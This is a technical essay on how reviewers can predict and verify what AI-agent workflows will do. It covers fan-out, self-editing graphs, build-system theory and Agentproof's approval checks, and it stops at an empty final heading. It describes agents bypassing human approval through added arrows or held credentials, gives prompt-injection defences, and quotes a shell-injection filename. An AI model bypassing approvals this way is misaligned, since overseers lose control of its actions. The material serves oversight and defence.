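Dynamic fan-out runs copies of a step in parallel, whereas a loop repeats the step one round at a time. For example, the invoice agent makes a copy of `check` for each new invoice. Fan-out needs no cycle, so both Airflow and LangGraph support it.

### How Airflow makes the copies

A programmer can create many Airflow tasks with a Python loop in the Dag file. Airflow runs the loop when it loads the file, so each task gets its own box in the drawing and a reviewer can count them. The loop doesn't work if the number of tasks depends on data that arrives later. In the design document for Airflow's solution, last revised in 2022, Berlin-Taylor described programmers' workarounds. Some set up a fixed number of workers and divided the files among them, which meant too many workers on some days and too few on others. Others wrote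 a task that launched a series of Dags and waited for them all.

Airflow's solution is called dynamic task mapping. For the invoice agent, it looks like this:

```
invoices = fetch()
results = check.partial(currency="USD").expand(invoice=invoices)
route(results)
```

`expand` names the argument that differs between copies, and `partial` sets the arguments that all copies share. When the run starts, Airflow has a single record for check. After fetch returns its list, the scheduler (the program that decides which tasks to start) replaces this record with one for each invoice. Each copy has its own state, log and retries. When all the copies have succeeded, route receives the collected results. As Berlin-Taylor put it, "The DAG itself is not changing," because the template still has one check node and only the realized graph grows.

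If `expand` gets two lists, Airflow creates a copy of the task for every combination of their values (the cross product). In an example from Apache Airflow, a task adds x and y, where x can be 2, 4 or 8 and y can be 5 or 10, so Airflow creates six copies. Airflow does not guarantee the order in which it creates them.

A cross product is useful for trying every combination of settings, but it is the wrong choice when the items belong in pairs. Suppose the programmer writes `check.expand(invoice=invoices, order=orders)` to compare each invoice with its purchase order. With three of each, Airflow makes nine copies, and six of them compare an invoice with the wrong order. With 300 of each, the code calls for 90,000 copies, of which 300 are useful.

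Airflow's `zip` function pairs the lists instead, but by default it stops at the end of the shorter one. If the list of orders is one short, the last invoice is never checked, and no task fails. If the missing order was in the middle of the list, later invoices are also compared with the wrong orders. The drawing doesn't reveal these errors because it shows one check node in every case.

If fetch finds no invoices, Airflow makes no copies of check and marks it as skipped. Under the default trigger rule, it then skips route as well. If the programmer gives route the rule `none_failed`, route runs with no results. This suits a task that reports "nothing to do today", but it can cause mistakes in a task that makes a decision. Python's `all` function returns true for an empty list, so a route function that tests whether all the checks passed would send an empty batch to the approve task.

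Airflow rejects one related mistake before the run. A task whose copies depend on an earlier task's output cannot have the trigger rule `always`, because that rule would start the task before that output exists.

### Mapped groups and the ban on nesting

A programmer can also map a group of tasks. In one of Airflow's examples, a group converts a file to another format and then fills in default values, and Airflow runs a copy of the group for each of two files. Each file's second task waits only for that file's first task. If the programmer maps the two tasks separately, no file gets its default values until Airflow has converted all of them.

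A reviewer who cares about the order of tasks has to look at how the programmer grouped them. If the invoice agent mapped a group containing check and pay, it could pay the first invoice before it had checked the last. If it mapped the two tasks separately, it would do the same work, but every check would have to finish before any payment.

A mapped group can contain a branch, in which case each copy's input determines its path. If each of 300 invoices can take either of two paths, there are 2^300 possible realized graphs. But as long as the copies do not affect each other, a reviewer can read the two paths once and know what can happen to any invoice.

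Airflow does not allow mapping inside a mapped group. For example, a group mapped over invoices cannot contain a task mapped over each invoice's lines. According to Apache Airflow, this would not be especially hard to build, but it would make the user interface considerably more complex, and most users may not need it. The developers may reconsider if users ask for it. For now, a programmer can write a task that puts the lines of all the invoices into one list and map over that. The rule happens to help reviewers, because they don't have to multiply the length of one unknown list by the lengths of others inside it.

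### How LangGraph makes the copies

An ordinary LangGraph edge passes the whole shared state to the next node. To give each copy its own input, the programmer writes a router that returns a list of Send objects:

```
def send_to_check(state):
    return [Send("check", {"invoice": i}) for i in state["invoices"]]

graph.add_conditional_edges("fetch", send_to_check, ["check"])
```

Each Send names a node and contains the input for one copy of it. According to LangChain's *Send*, this input can differ from the graph's state, so a copy of check receives only one invoice unless the router adds more. All the copies run in the next super-step. A reducer then merges their results into the shared state, usually by appending them to a list, and route runs once on the combined list.

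LangChain's *How to create map-reduce branches for parallel execution* gives an example in which a model decides how many copies of a node to run. The model lists subjects related to a topic, a copy of the node generate_joke writes a joke about each subject, and a last node picks the best joke. For the topic "animals", the model listed lions, elephants, penguins and dolphins, so the run made four copies. The prompt asks for two to five subjects, but the code accepts a list of any length. The drawing has one arrow to one generate_joke node, as it would if the run always wrote a single joke.

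Combining Send with the invoice agent's loop creates a problem that the drawing also doesn't show. If the arrow from request_info back to check is an ordinary edge, check receives the whole shared state instead of a single invoice, and code that expects one invoice will fail. The programmer needs a second router there that sends back only the invoices that were missing information.

The reducer also causes a problem by adding new results to the old ones. Suppose route requests more information whenever any result in the list shows that something is missing. The first round's result is still in the list after the supplier has answered, so the loop never ends. Route has to check only the latest result for each invoice.

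An empty list has a different effect in LangGraph than in Airflow. If fetch finds no invoices, the router returns no Send objects, so no node receives a message and the run ends immediately, even though the drawing of the invoice agent has no arrow from fetch to END.

LangGraph also places fewer restrictions on what creates the copies. In Airflow, a mapped task fails if the earlier task returns text instead of a list. A LangGraph router is ordinary Python, which can loop over text. If fetch returned the text "INV-7" instead of a list containing it, the router above would create five copies of check, one for each character.

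A router can send different items to different nodes. According to LangChain, a Command can also contain Send objects, so a node can create copies without a router. That node may itself be a copy. If each of 300 copies of check sent ten invoice lines to another node, the next super-step would have 3,000 copies of that other node.

### AWS Step Functions and GitHub Actions

AWS Step Functions, Amazon's cloud workflow service, has separate step types for fixed and dynamic parallel work. According to AWS, a Parallel state runs a fixed number of branches written into the workflow, while a Map state runs the same steps for every item in a list. A reviewer can therefore tell from the step type whether the number of parallel copies depends on the data.

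AWS's *Using Map state in Inline mode in Step Functions workflows* uses the example of a delivery with five shipped items. The Map state calls a function named ship-val once for each item, and the programmer can pass all five calls a shared value, such as the courier's name. Steps inside a Map state can lead only to each other, and no outside step can lead into them, so a reviewer can read them as a closed unit. This isn't possible for a LangGraph node that any Send can reach.

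In the Map state's default mode, one failed iteration stops the others and makes the whole state fail. If the Map state has a retry rule, the retry reruns every iteration, including those that succeeded. If each iteration pays one of 300 invoices and one payment fails, the retry could pay some of the other invoices a second time, unless the bank recognises duplicates. In Airflow, by contrast, each copy retries separately.

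GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other jobs for software projects, calls its version a matrix. In GitHub's *About matrix strategies*, a matrix of three software versions and two operating systems produces six jobs. Another example excludes three of twelve combinations, leaving nine jobs. In both examples the lists are in the workflow file, so a reviewer can work out every job in advance. But a matrix can also take its list from an earlier job's output or from the event that started the workflow. The keyword is the same in either case, so a reviewer has to check where the list comes from before relying on a count.

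### When the data supplies the command

In the cases so far, the data determines how many copies run and what each one works on. In some graphs it also determines what the copies do.

An example in Airflow's documentation has a task named "bash" that runs shell commands. The programmer maps the argument `bash_command` over a list of two commands, so one copy of the task prints a number with `echo` and the other with `printf`. The drawing shows one box named "bash", without the commands. In this example a reviewer can still find them, because the programmer typed the list into the Dag file.

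The same argument can take its list from an earlier task. In one of Berlin-Taylor's examples, a task returns two commands, one to list the files in a folder and one to print the file of user accounts, and Airflow runs each in its own copy of a later task. The commands are written into the first task's code, but that task could also get them from a model or a web page. A reviewer would then know only that the run will carry out some number of shell commands, limited by what the machine allows.

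Compare this with Airflow's example of files arriving in a storage folder. The programmer fixes the function, the connection and the storage location, and maps only the file name. Every copy counts the lines of one file, whatever the file is called. Another example falls between the two. It copies each file to one of two locations, and a short function chooses the location from the file's extension:

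| What differs between copies | What a reviewer knows before the run | What the data decides |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Each copy counts the lines of one file in a known location | Which files, and how many |
| File name and destination, chosen from two in the code | Each copy puts one file in one of two known locations | Which files, how many, and which of the two locations |
| Shell command | Each copy runs a shell command | What the command does, and how many there are |

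Reviewers should therefore check which arguments are in `partial` and which are in `expand`. With the variant `expand_kwargs`, each item in the list supplies several arguments by name. If an earlier task returns that list, the data also determines which arguments vary.

Fixing the command in advance does not help if the code pastes the data into it. Suppose the task counts the lines in a file by running `wc -l` followed by the file name. If a supplier names a file `a.csv; rm -r invoices`, the shell counts the lines in a.csv and then deletes the folder "invoices", because it treats the text after the semicolon as a new command.

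Apache Airflow warns that its shell task does not make such text safe. It tells programmers to keep the command fixed and pass the data separately as an environment variable, a named value the command can read. GitHub's matrix example passes a colour to a fixed command this way.

This is an easy mistake to make, and Airflow's own documentation contained it. stack.watch's *Apache Airflow BashOperator unsanitized dag_run.conf leads to code exec* (2026) describes a documentation example that passed along settings a user enters when starting a run, in a way that could let the user run code on the machine that carries out the tasks. Anyone who had copied the example into a Dag had to find and fix it there.

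### Three invoices and 300 invoices

Suppose the invoice agent finds three invoices on one day and 300 on another, and on both days nothing is missing, a person approves the batch and the payment succeeds. The first run has eight tasks: fetch, three checks, route, approve, pay and confirm. The second has 305. Both runs take six super-steps, and the drawing is the same for both.

| Question | 3 invoices | 300 invoices |
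|---|---|---|
| Which actions? | The steps in the drawing | The same steps |
| In what order? | All checks before route, in no set order among themselves | The same |
| How many times? | 3 checks, 1 payment call | 300 checks, 1 payment call |
| With what inputs? | 3 invoices that the reviewer has not seen | 300 invoices that the reviewer has not seen |

The people who send the invoices determine how many times check runs, but not how many payment calls there are, because pay makes a single call for the whole batch. If the programmer made a copy of pay for each invoice, there would be 300 payment calls, but the drawing would still have one pay node. A reviewer should find out which nodes have copies and look especially closely at any that spend money, send messages or delete things.

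The number of copies matters even though they all run the same code, because a model's errors add up over many checks just as they do over many choices. At 99% accuracy per check, a run with three checks gets them all right about 97% of the time, but a run with 300 does so only about 5% of the time. A test with three invoices would probably show no errors.

There are also mistakes that no single copy can detect. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice twice. Each copy of check compares its invoice with the original order, finds that they match and passes it. Neither copy can read the other's result, so route has to look for duplicates once the results are together, and the drawing doesn't show whether it does. The person at approve might spot two identical invoices among three, but is much less likely to find them among 300.

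The number of tasks can also be lower than the number of actions. *AIP 104 Task Iteration TI and Dynamic Task Batching DTB* (Blain, 2026), a draft proposal for Airflow, would let one task work through a whole list, because a separate task for every item puts a heavy load on the scheduler and its database. In its example, a Dag makes 100 requests to a website. With mapping, Airflow runs 100 tasks, and its interface shows the state and log of each one. Under the proposal, Airflow would run one task, and the interface would not show the separate requests. In both cases, a reviewer would see one node before the run.

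## Graphs that are generated or edited during the run

The invoice agent uses the same kinds of step for 300 invoices as for three, because nothing in its graph can add a new kind. Suppose an invoice arrives in Swiss francs and the graph has no step that converts currencies. A more flexible agent could write a *convert* step, connect it between check and route, and continue the run, but a reviewer who read only the template would not have seen that step.

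### When a system decides the structure, and how much it can change

Yue and colleagues describe such systems with two scales. One records when the system settles the structure of the graph: offline (before anyone uses it), pre-execution (for each request, before any step runs) or in-execution (while steps are running). The other records how much the structure can vary once the system is in use. These four methods from their survey show the range:

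| How much can change | When | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Offline | AFlow | Tries out many graphs built from set operations, scores their results and cost, and keeps a good one |
| Select | Pre-execution | Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration | Estimates how hard a request is, then chooses how many steps, which operations and which models to use |
| Generate | Pre-execution | Assemble Your Crew | Picks agent roles and the links between them one at a time until it has a DAG for the request |
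| Edit | In-execution | DyFlow | Runs part of the work, then uses the results to revise its goals and choose the next operations |

AFlow may test a great many graphs, but a reviewer only has to read the one it keeps.

Selection is nearly as easy to review, because the system can only switch on parts of an existing larger graph. Adaptive Graph Pruning, another selection method, starts with a team of agents that can all message each other and removes the agents and links that a task doesn't need. If no agent in the full team can send money, no team selected from it can either. For the same reason, selection can't add a missing step, so it would help with the Swiss invoice only if the author had already included the convert step in the graph.

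A generated graph is complete before its first step runs, so a person could review it, but each request produces a new one. A company that handles 1,000 requests a day would have 1,000 graphs to read. Approving one graph may not tell a reviewer much about whether the next is acceptable, even if the two requests mean the same thing. RobustFlow, a method described by Yue and colleagues, is meant to make a generator produce more consistent graphs for requests that differ only in wording. In practice, a program has to do most of the checking, and this works best when the generator must write in a strict format.

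When a system edits its graph during the run, the full graph never exists beforehand. Some systems draft a graph in advance and then edit it. AutoAgents, for example, drafts a team and a plan before the run, then lets observer agents revise both during it, so the agents may replace a draft that a person has already approved.

Yue and colleagues advise using the least flexibility the work requires. They would start with a fixed graph, add selection if requests differ mainly in difficulty, generate graphs only if requests need different structures, and reserve editing during the run for work where early results reveal something no plan could have anticipated. They offer this as a pattern across papers and note that the field has no theory of when generation is necessary. They also cite OneFlow, which argues that a single agent can reproduce some of the gains credited to teams of agents when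 all the roles use the same model. Limiting flexibility also helps reviewers, because each increase leaves them less to read before the run.

### Three classes of task from build systems

Build systems turn source files into finished software, running each step after the steps it depends on. Their designers have had to work out how much of a task graph can be known before the run. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) sorts tasks into classes by how they find their dependencies, the earlier results they need. The class names (applicative, selective and monadic) come from the programming language Haskell, and the examples are spreadsheet formulas, because Excel also has to calculate cells in the right order.

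The formula `A1 + A2` is *applicative*, meaning that it always needs the same two cells, whatever numbers they contain. A program can find these dependencies without doing any arithmetic. It runs the formula with a stand-in for the function that fetches a cell's value. The stand-in records the name of each cell requested, here A1 and A2, and returns no value. This works because the choice of which cells to fetch doesn't depend on any cell's value.

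The formula `IF(C1=1, B2, A2)` is *selective* because it needs C1 and then either B2 or A2. Before the run, a program can list both B2 and A2 as possible dependencies but can't determine which will be needed. Mokhov, Lukyanov and colleagues (2019) introduced this class in *Selective Applicative Functors*. The programmer declares every possible action in advance, and which of them execute is decided during the run.

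The formula `INDIRECT("A" & C1)` is *monadic*. It joins the letter A to the value of C1 and fetches the cell with that name, so if C1 is 57, it fetches A57. C1 may be the result of a long calculation, and the name of the next dependency isn't known until that calculation finishes. The stand-in doesn't work here, because it returns no value from which to make the name.

The same problem arises with ordinary files in build systems. In another example from Mokhov and colleagues, one task writes a list of files to release.txt, and a later task packs those files into an archive for a software release. If somebody adds a README file to the list of documents, the build system Shake must rebuild and read release.txt before it can determine that the archive depends on README.

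A task can be monadic even if it uses no outside data. The Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers, is an example. To compute its value for (2, 1), a program first computes its value for (2, 0), which is 3, and then its value for (1, 3), where the 3 is the result of the first step. The inputs determine both steps, but the program can identify the second only by carrying out the first.

### Possible steps and guaranteed steps

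For a selective task, a program can list everything that might happen (an over-approximation) or only what must happen (an under-approximation). The OCaml package *preface* describes the second as "a list of effects that are guaranteed to occur". For `IF(C1=1, B2, A2)`, the possible list contains C1, B2 and A2, and the guaranteed list contains only C1. A Haskell library for selective tasks, published on Hackage, can produce both. Its documentation explains that a program listing the possible steps must not skip the branches a run would skip, because its purpose is to find them.

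The invoice agent's possible list contains all seven of its working steps. If at least one invoice arrives and nothing fails, the guaranteed list contains fetch, check and route. If no invoices arrive and a router creates the copies of check with Send, only fetch is guaranteed to run.

A reviewer needs the possible list to confirm that no run can issue a refund. Confirming that every run writes an entry in the audit log requires the guaranteed list, because a log step on the possible list might sit on a branch that most runs never take.

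A list of possible steps can also show a cycle that no run will complete. Mokhov and colleagues give this pair of formulas:

```
B1 = IF(C1=1, B2, A2)
B2 = IF(C1=1, A1, B1)
```

Cell B1 may need B2, and B2 may need B1, so the possible dependencies form a cycle. But one of the two cells can always be calculated first, because B2 takes its value from A1 if C1 is 1, and B1 takes its value from A2 otherwise. Excel can handle this pair, but the build tool Make could not, because it puts tasks in order before it starts. A reviewer who finds a cycle in a drawing of the graph therefore still has to check whether the conditions allow a run to go round it.

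### Where branches, loops, fan-out and replanning belong

The parts of a task graph fall into these classes roughly as follows:

| Part of the graph | Class | What a reviewer can list before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | Applicative | Every step |
| Branch with listed destinations | Selective | Every possible step and every guaranteed one |
| Loop with a limit | Selective, once unrolled | Every possible step and the most times it can run |
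| Loop without a limit | Selective, but the unrolled list never ends | The kinds of step, but not how often they run |
| Fan-out over a list from an earlier step | Monadic | The kind of step, but not how many copies |
| Command supplied by data or a model | Monadic | Only what the machine allows |
| Replanning | Monadic | Only what the rules for editing allow |

A choice is selective if a program can go through a list of its possible answers and monadic if it can't, regardless of who makes the choice. The library on Hackage has a function, `bindS`, that lets a later step depend on an earlier result as long as that result comes from a finite set. If C1 could only be 1 or 2, `INDIRECT("A" & C1)` would be no harder to analyze than an IF that chooses between two cells. In the same way, a model that must answer "request_info", "approve" or "END" makes a selective choice, while a model that writes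 the next command in its own words makes a monadic one. Restricting the answers is an easy way to make a graph reviewable.

A choice made with LangGraph's `goto` is technically selective because a graph has a finite number of nodes. But the list of possible targets then contains every node, including `pay`, which can make it too long to help a reviewer.

Mokhov and colleagues leave cyclic dependencies out of their framework, as most build systems do, and recommend rewriting loops as a series of repeated steps with a limit. Their example is the typesetting program LaTeX, which may have to process a document several times before its page references stop changing. Occasionally they never do, and the build would not finish without a limit. Excel can also repeat a formula that refers to its own cell, but by default it stops after 100 rounds.

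This classification fits fan-out least well. In *Free Applicative Functors*, Capriotti and Kaposi (2014) describe a program that fetches a list of blog posts and then sends one request per post to update an email address. They show that no function can count the requests before the run, because the number depends on how many posts the site has. An applicative program's requests can be counted by going through its operations. By this test, the blog program is in the same class as a program that runs whatever commands the website sends back. A reviewer should treat the two very differently, since every update request in the blog program does the same thing. If the programmer also capped the list at 300 posts, the program would become selective, with 300 optional copies of one request.

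The classes also don't restrict the values that pass between steps. The order pipeline from the Airflow tutorial is applicative in the build-system sense, and would remain so if its orders came from a live database. Capriotti and Kaposi use a stricter definition, in which the address and content of every web request must be known before the first one is sent. A reviewer could read every input to such a program, but the program could not even copy a page from one server to another, and few agents would be useful under that restriction.

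Real systems also have ways around their own limits. Mitchell (2014) pointed out two in Make, which is nominally applicative. A makefile, the file that describes the tasks, can run a command and insert its output before Make works out the dependencies. It can also include extra rules generated by the build itself. Mitchell suspected that every applicative build system has some such mechanism. A reviewer who hears that a workflow tool "only allows DAGs" should therefore ask whether a step can write part of the next graph, much as an Airflow task can start another run of its own Dag.

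When a model chooses the path, two runs of an agent with identical inputs can use different steps, which is rare in software builds. Mokhov and colleagues consider a formula that fetches A1 or A2 at random, but remark that most real build tasks are random only in their results, not in their dependencies. Shake stores the graph from the previous build and uses it to decide what to rebuild, which is sound because the same files lead to the same dependencies. The graph from an agent's last run is much weaker evidence about its next run.

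### Dynamic derivations in Nix

Nix, a tool for building and installing software, is a working example of how a system can handle the move from fixed to growing graphs. Zwinger (2026) explains in *Nix*, a bachelor's thesis reviewing research on the tool, that Nix encourages programmers to separate planning from building. Nix first turns all the package descriptions into *derivations*, its recipes for individual builds, and then carries them out. A person or a program can inspect the complete set of recipes between the two stages.

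*Import from derivation* breaks this separation. It lets the description of one package depend on the contents of another that Nix has yet to build, so Nix has to stop planning, build the other package, read the result and resume. Zwinger gives an example in which an inner package waits 10 seconds and writes a line of text, and an outer package copies that line into its own output. If the programmer changes the wait to 20 seconds, the text stays the same and so does the outer package. Nix still has to run the 20-second inner build to determine whether the plan has changed, and a reviewer would have to do the same.

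Nixpkgs, the main collection of Nix packages, bans import from derivation for reasons of speed rather than review, since the standard version of Nix can't continue planning while it waits for a build. Programmers still use the feature outside Nixpkgs.

*Dynamic derivations* avoid the wait by letting a build step produce new recipes, which Nix adds to the graph while other work continues. In a C or C++ build, for example, the compiler reports which files each source file needs, and a small program turns the report into recipes. Nix then compiles each source file separately, so a later change to one file doesn't force a full rebuild. The feature is still experimental, and nixpkgs doesn't allow it yet.

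The C++ case is fairly easy to accept because the program that writes the recipes is short and always writes the same kind of recipe. A reviewer who has read that program knows what any new node will do, but not how many there will be. When an agent writes its own new steps, the reviewer has no such program to read.

### Replanning and scripts written by a model

*Replanning* means that a system changes the remaining steps after looking at the results so far. AgentConductor writes a graph as a text file, runs it, and writes a new graph for the same problem if the first one was invalid, failed or cost too much. It stops when it succeeds or runs out of budget. AOrchestra lets the controlling agent create a new agent at any point, as it would make any other tool call. QualityFlow keeps most of the graph fixed and uses a quality check to decide whether to submit the answer, clarify the problem,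 go back to an earlier version or continue. This decision is selective because the possible answers form a short list.

Few of these systems have a firm limit. Yue and colleagues' table of representative methods lists eleven that edit the graph during the run, including AutoAgents, and only AgentConductor treats its budget as a hard constraint. Two others try to keep cost low, and eight don't account for it. Anyone deploying one of these research systems could add an external limit, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that the method includes one.

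Parts of a run can stay predictable even when the agent replans. Capriotti and Kaposi show how to place an applicative section inside a monadic program so that the program can count the section's operations before running them. An agent could work the same way, by writing a fixed graph for the next stretch, running it, and writing another. A program could check each graph before it ran, but nobody could review the whole run in advance.

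Some systems have a model write an *orchestration script* instead of a graph. The script is the code that decides which steps run and in what order. The survey by Yue and colleagues describes two such systems. ADAS has a model write complete agent systems as code and keeps the best ones for reuse, and WorkflowLLM trains a model to write workflow code directly from a request. Yue and colleagues observe that code leaves the graph implicit and that a restricted format with typed operations is easier to check.

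For the invoice agent, a model might write this script:

```
invoices = fetch()
results = run_copies(check, invoices)
if anything_missing(results):
    plan = ask_model("What should happen next?", results)
    run(plan)
elif approve(invoices):
    pay(invoices)
```

A person could read this script in a minute and learn that it checks every invoice and that the payment on its last line needs an approval. But `run(plan)` carries out whatever the model answers, and nothing prevents that answer from containing another payment. In build-system terms, an earlier step has to produce the plan as its result before the run can interpret it. Mokhov and colleagues describe the same arrangement for spreadsheets whose formulas are themselves values, where a program first looks up the formula and then calculates it.

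Replacing the free answer with a choice from a list, such as "request_info" or "stop", fixes this. The script then contains every step it can take, except what happens inside each function.

If the model writes the script before fetching any invoices, no supplier can influence the code, and a person can approve it before the first step runs. If it writes the script after reading the invoices, text in one of them may have shaped the code, and the person approving it would also have to check for that.

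### Rules for later edits

Yue and colleagues define a template in five parts, the last of which is the set of changes the system allows. A reviewer can't predict which edits an agent will make, but can examine this set. If the template has a property that no allowed edit can destroy, the property holds after any number of edits, so it holds for every realized graph.

Inserting a new step into an existing arrow preserves the property that every path to pay goes through approve. When the agent puts convert between check and route, every path in the new graph visits the same steps in the same order as a path in the old graph, except that it may also visit convert.

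An edit that adds an arrow between existing steps can destroy the property even if the programmer forbids new arrows into pay. The template already has an arrow from confirm to pay, for retrying failed payments. If the agent adds an arrow from route to confirm, the run can reach confirm with a batch nobody has approved. Confirm finds no successful payment, treats this as a failure and sends the run to the pay step. The rule therefore has to cover whole paths to pay, and a program has to check it again after each edit that adds an arrow, because a check of the template doesn't cover the edited graph.

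A new step contains code, so the rules have to limit which tools it can use as well as its arrows. Otherwise, convert could call the bank itself. A new step between approve and pay could also change the batch in the shared state after the person had approved it. The programmer can forbid insertions at that point, or have pay compare the batch with the approved copy and stop if they differ.

Two defences for AI agents apply rules of this kind. IPIGuard, a defence against prompt injection, has the agent plan a graph of tool calls and then allows only limited expansion of that graph during the run. ControlValve, which protects multi-agent systems, defines a control-flow graph of which agent may follow which and enforces it while the agents work. ControlValve in effect reduces editing to selection among permitted paths, so a reviewer can read the permitted graph as an over-approximation of every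 run. With IPIGuard, the reviewer needs to read both the plan and the limits on expanding it.

How useful a limit on expansion is depends on what the added steps can do. If they can only read data, every payment is already in the plan, and the reviewer can count the payments. But the data they read may supply the amount or account number for a payment. Read-only steps can also leak information. If the agent fetches a web page and includes a supplier's account number in the URL, the website's owner receives the number.

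## Checking every path before the run

Whether or not an agent edits its graph, a reviewer wants to know that no combination of branches and loops leads to an unapproved payment. The invoice agent has infinitely many paths, but a program can check all of them without going through them one at a time.

### Why "never" carries over to the run and "can" may not

If the drawing contains every arrow, the template over-approximates the runs. Every run takes one of the template's paths, but some of those paths may be impossible.

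Every run is one of the paths, so something that never happens on any path never happens in any run. Many useful guarantees have this form. For example, "a person always approves before the first payment" means that no path reaches `pay` without passing through `approve`. But something that happens on some path may not be possible in any run.

In the earlier workflow with ten two-way choices, the second and ninth both test for batches over $10,000. If the second sends large batches to a credit check and the ninth sends them to a bank transfer, a program that follows arrows reports a path that reaches the transfer without a credit check, although no run can take that path. The programmer could avoid this false positive by moving the transfer into the same branch as the credit check, so that the arrows connect the two.

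### How Agentproof reads a graph

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a program of the same name that checks the paths of agent workflows. It first translates a workflow from one of four frameworks into a common format:

- In LangGraph, the programmer lists the nodes and edges, and Agentproof reads them from the finished graph.
- In CrewAI, the programmer lists tasks and chooses whether they run in sequence or under a manager. Agentproof makes a node for each task and works out the arrows from that choice and from which tasks use the results of others.
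- In AutoGen, agents take turns in a group chat. Agentproof draws an arrow from each agent to those that may speak next.
- In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the programmer nests agents inside others that run them in sequence, in parallel or in a loop. Agentproof flattens the nesting into one graph.

In the common format, each node has a kind, such as LLM, tool, router or human, and each tool node lists the tools it can call. Agentproof then runs six structural checks:

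| Check | The graph passes if |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | Arrows lead from the start to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | Arrows lead to an exit from every node that the start can reach |
| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing arrow |
| Router shape | Every arrow out of a router is conditional |
| Human step | At least one node is a human step |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node names its tools |

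The invoice agent passes all six if its nodes have the right kinds, but Agentproof might misclassify them because it recognises a human step in LangGraph by finding "human" in the node's name. It would therefore classify `approve` as an LLM node and report that the graph has no human step. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A node named `human_readable_summary` would count as a human step even if no person sees the summary. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for the markers that make LangGraph pause a run instead. Until then, a programmer can rename the node or describe the graph by hand. *Agentproof*, the tool's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), has an example in which the programmer labels the review step as human.

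Passing the two reachability checks shows that a run can end, but does not guarantee that it will. The invoice agent passes both, although its payment loop may never stop. A failed check is stronger evidence, because no run can leave a loop that has no exit, whichever branches the routers select.

### Deleting the approval step

The human-step check requires only one human node somewhere in the graph, which could be on a branch that never leads to a payment. Agentproof has an optional, stricter version. The programmer names the sensitive tools, and Agentproof deletes every human node and its arrows from a copy of the graph, then searches from the start. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, some path leads there without going through a human node.

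For the invoice agent, the sensitive tool is the bank call in pay. With approve deleted, the search goes from START to fetch, check and route, and from there to request_info and END. The arrow from confirm to pay remains, but nothing leads to confirm any more, so the search never reaches pay. The check therefore passes, which means every run must go through approve before its first payment.

The search visits each node at most once. To find out whether a run of the workflow with ten choices can skip the credit check and still reach the payment, a reviewer can delete the credit check and search about 30 nodes instead of reading 1,024 paths. The same method catches the bad edit in which an agent adds an arrow from route to confirm. The search would then reach pay through confirm, and Agentproof would print that path.

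A pass means that the run visits the approval step, not that the person agrees. If a programmer sends refusals to END but forgets to delete the old arrow from approve to pay, the graph still passes the check but pays the invoices after a refusal.

The check also works only if the approval is in the graph. According to *Guarded Commits* (2026), many companies handle approvals in an external system, so the program that runs the workflow cannot require one on every path. Even an approval inside the graph protects only the payments that go through pay. In the paper's example, an agent writes code and a person approves it before the workflow merges it into the main version. If the agent holds the merge credential, it can call the merge service directly and bypass the person. Similarly, an agent inside check that holds the bank credential could pay an invoice without reaching pay.

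### A second payment on the same approval

The invoice agent passes the stricter check, but this path is still legal:

```
START → fetch → check → route → approve → pay → confirm → pay
```

The path contains two payment calls and one approval. Agentproof doesn't report it because the path visits a human step before the pay step. To catch the second payment, the reviewer needs a rule about the order in which steps repeat.

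Agentproof has a small language for such rules, based on *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. A rule can take seven forms:

| Form | Example | Meaning in Agentproof |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | `G !refund` | The run never issues a refund |
| Implication | `pay -> F approve` | After a payment, an approval must come before the next payment |
| Until | `a U b` | a must hold at every step until b occurs |
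| Bounded response | `fetch_pii -> F[<=3] anonymize` | After fetching personal data, the run must anonymize it within three steps |
| Response chain | `draft -> F review -> F send` | After a draft, a review and then a send must follow before the next draft |
| Conjunction | `(rule) AND (rule)` | Both rules hold |
| Disjunction | `(rule) OR (rule)` | At least one rule holds |

(In Agentproof's full notation, the names of tools have the prefix `tool:`.)

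The invoice agent needs the rule `pay -> F approve`. Agentproof reports a violation of this rule only when a second payment comes with no approval since the first. The rule looks backwards because F normally means "eventually", which would require an approval at some time after each payment.

Programmers can easily misjudge what such a rule covers. Xavier and colleagues list `deploy -> F approve` as a policy called "Deploy approval", but a run that deploys software once without approval doesn't violate it. PyPI describes a rule of the same form as "fetch must be followed by validate", but a run that fetches data once, stores it and ends without validating it doesn't violate that rule either. The language also has no direct way to write "no payment until an approval", because the until form refers to events that occur, not to their absence. A reviewer therefore needs both methods for the invoice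 agent. Deleting the approval step covers the first payment, and the rule covers every later one.

### Nodes and rule states together

Agentproof turns each rule into a small finite-state machine. The machine for `pay -> F approve` has three states. It starts *idle*, and a payment moves it to *waiting*. An approval moves it back to idle, but a second payment before then moves it to *violated*, where it stays. No other node changes the state.

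To check the rule before the run, Agentproof searches over pairs, each made of a node that is about to run and the state of the rule at that moment. The invoice agent has 9 nodes and the rule has 3 states, so there are at most 27 pairs. This combination of graph and rule is called a *product*. The search starts with (START, idle) and goes like this:

| Pair | Effect of running the node | New pairs |
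|---|---|---|
| (START, idle) | None | (fetch, idle) |
| (fetch, idle) | None | (check, idle) |
| (check, idle) | None | (route, idle) |
| (route, idle) | None | (request_info, idle), (approve, idle), (END, idle) |
| (request_info, idle) | None | None, because (check, idle) is already there |
| (approve, idle) | The rule stays idle | (pay, idle) |
| (pay, idle) | The rule moves to waiting | (confirm, waiting) |
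| (confirm, waiting) | None | (pay, waiting), (END, waiting) |
| (pay, waiting) | The rule moves to violated | (confirm, violated) |

The twelfth pair, (confirm, violated), breaks the rule. Agentproof records how it reached each pair, so it can print the path with two payments as evidence.

The payment loop can repeat forever, but the search has to stop because there are only 27 pairs. The reviewer doesn't need to unroll the loop or know its limit. This matters most when the rule holds. If the programmer redirects the retry arrow from confirm to approve, so that every retry needs a new approval, the search finds 11 pairs, none of which violates the rule. No path through this graph pays twice on one approval, however many times it retries.

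The company might not want that change. The original agent retries only when confirm finds that the payment failed, so a second call may be harmless, depending on whether confirm is right. If the bank is slow and confirm reports the delay as a failure, the supplier receives the money twice. The search can't separate these cases because it tracks which steps ran, not what they returned. It shows that two payment calls can follow one approval, and a person has to judge whether two payments could go through. A cap on retries would limit the number of calls, but it wouldn't add an approval.

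### What the evaluation measured

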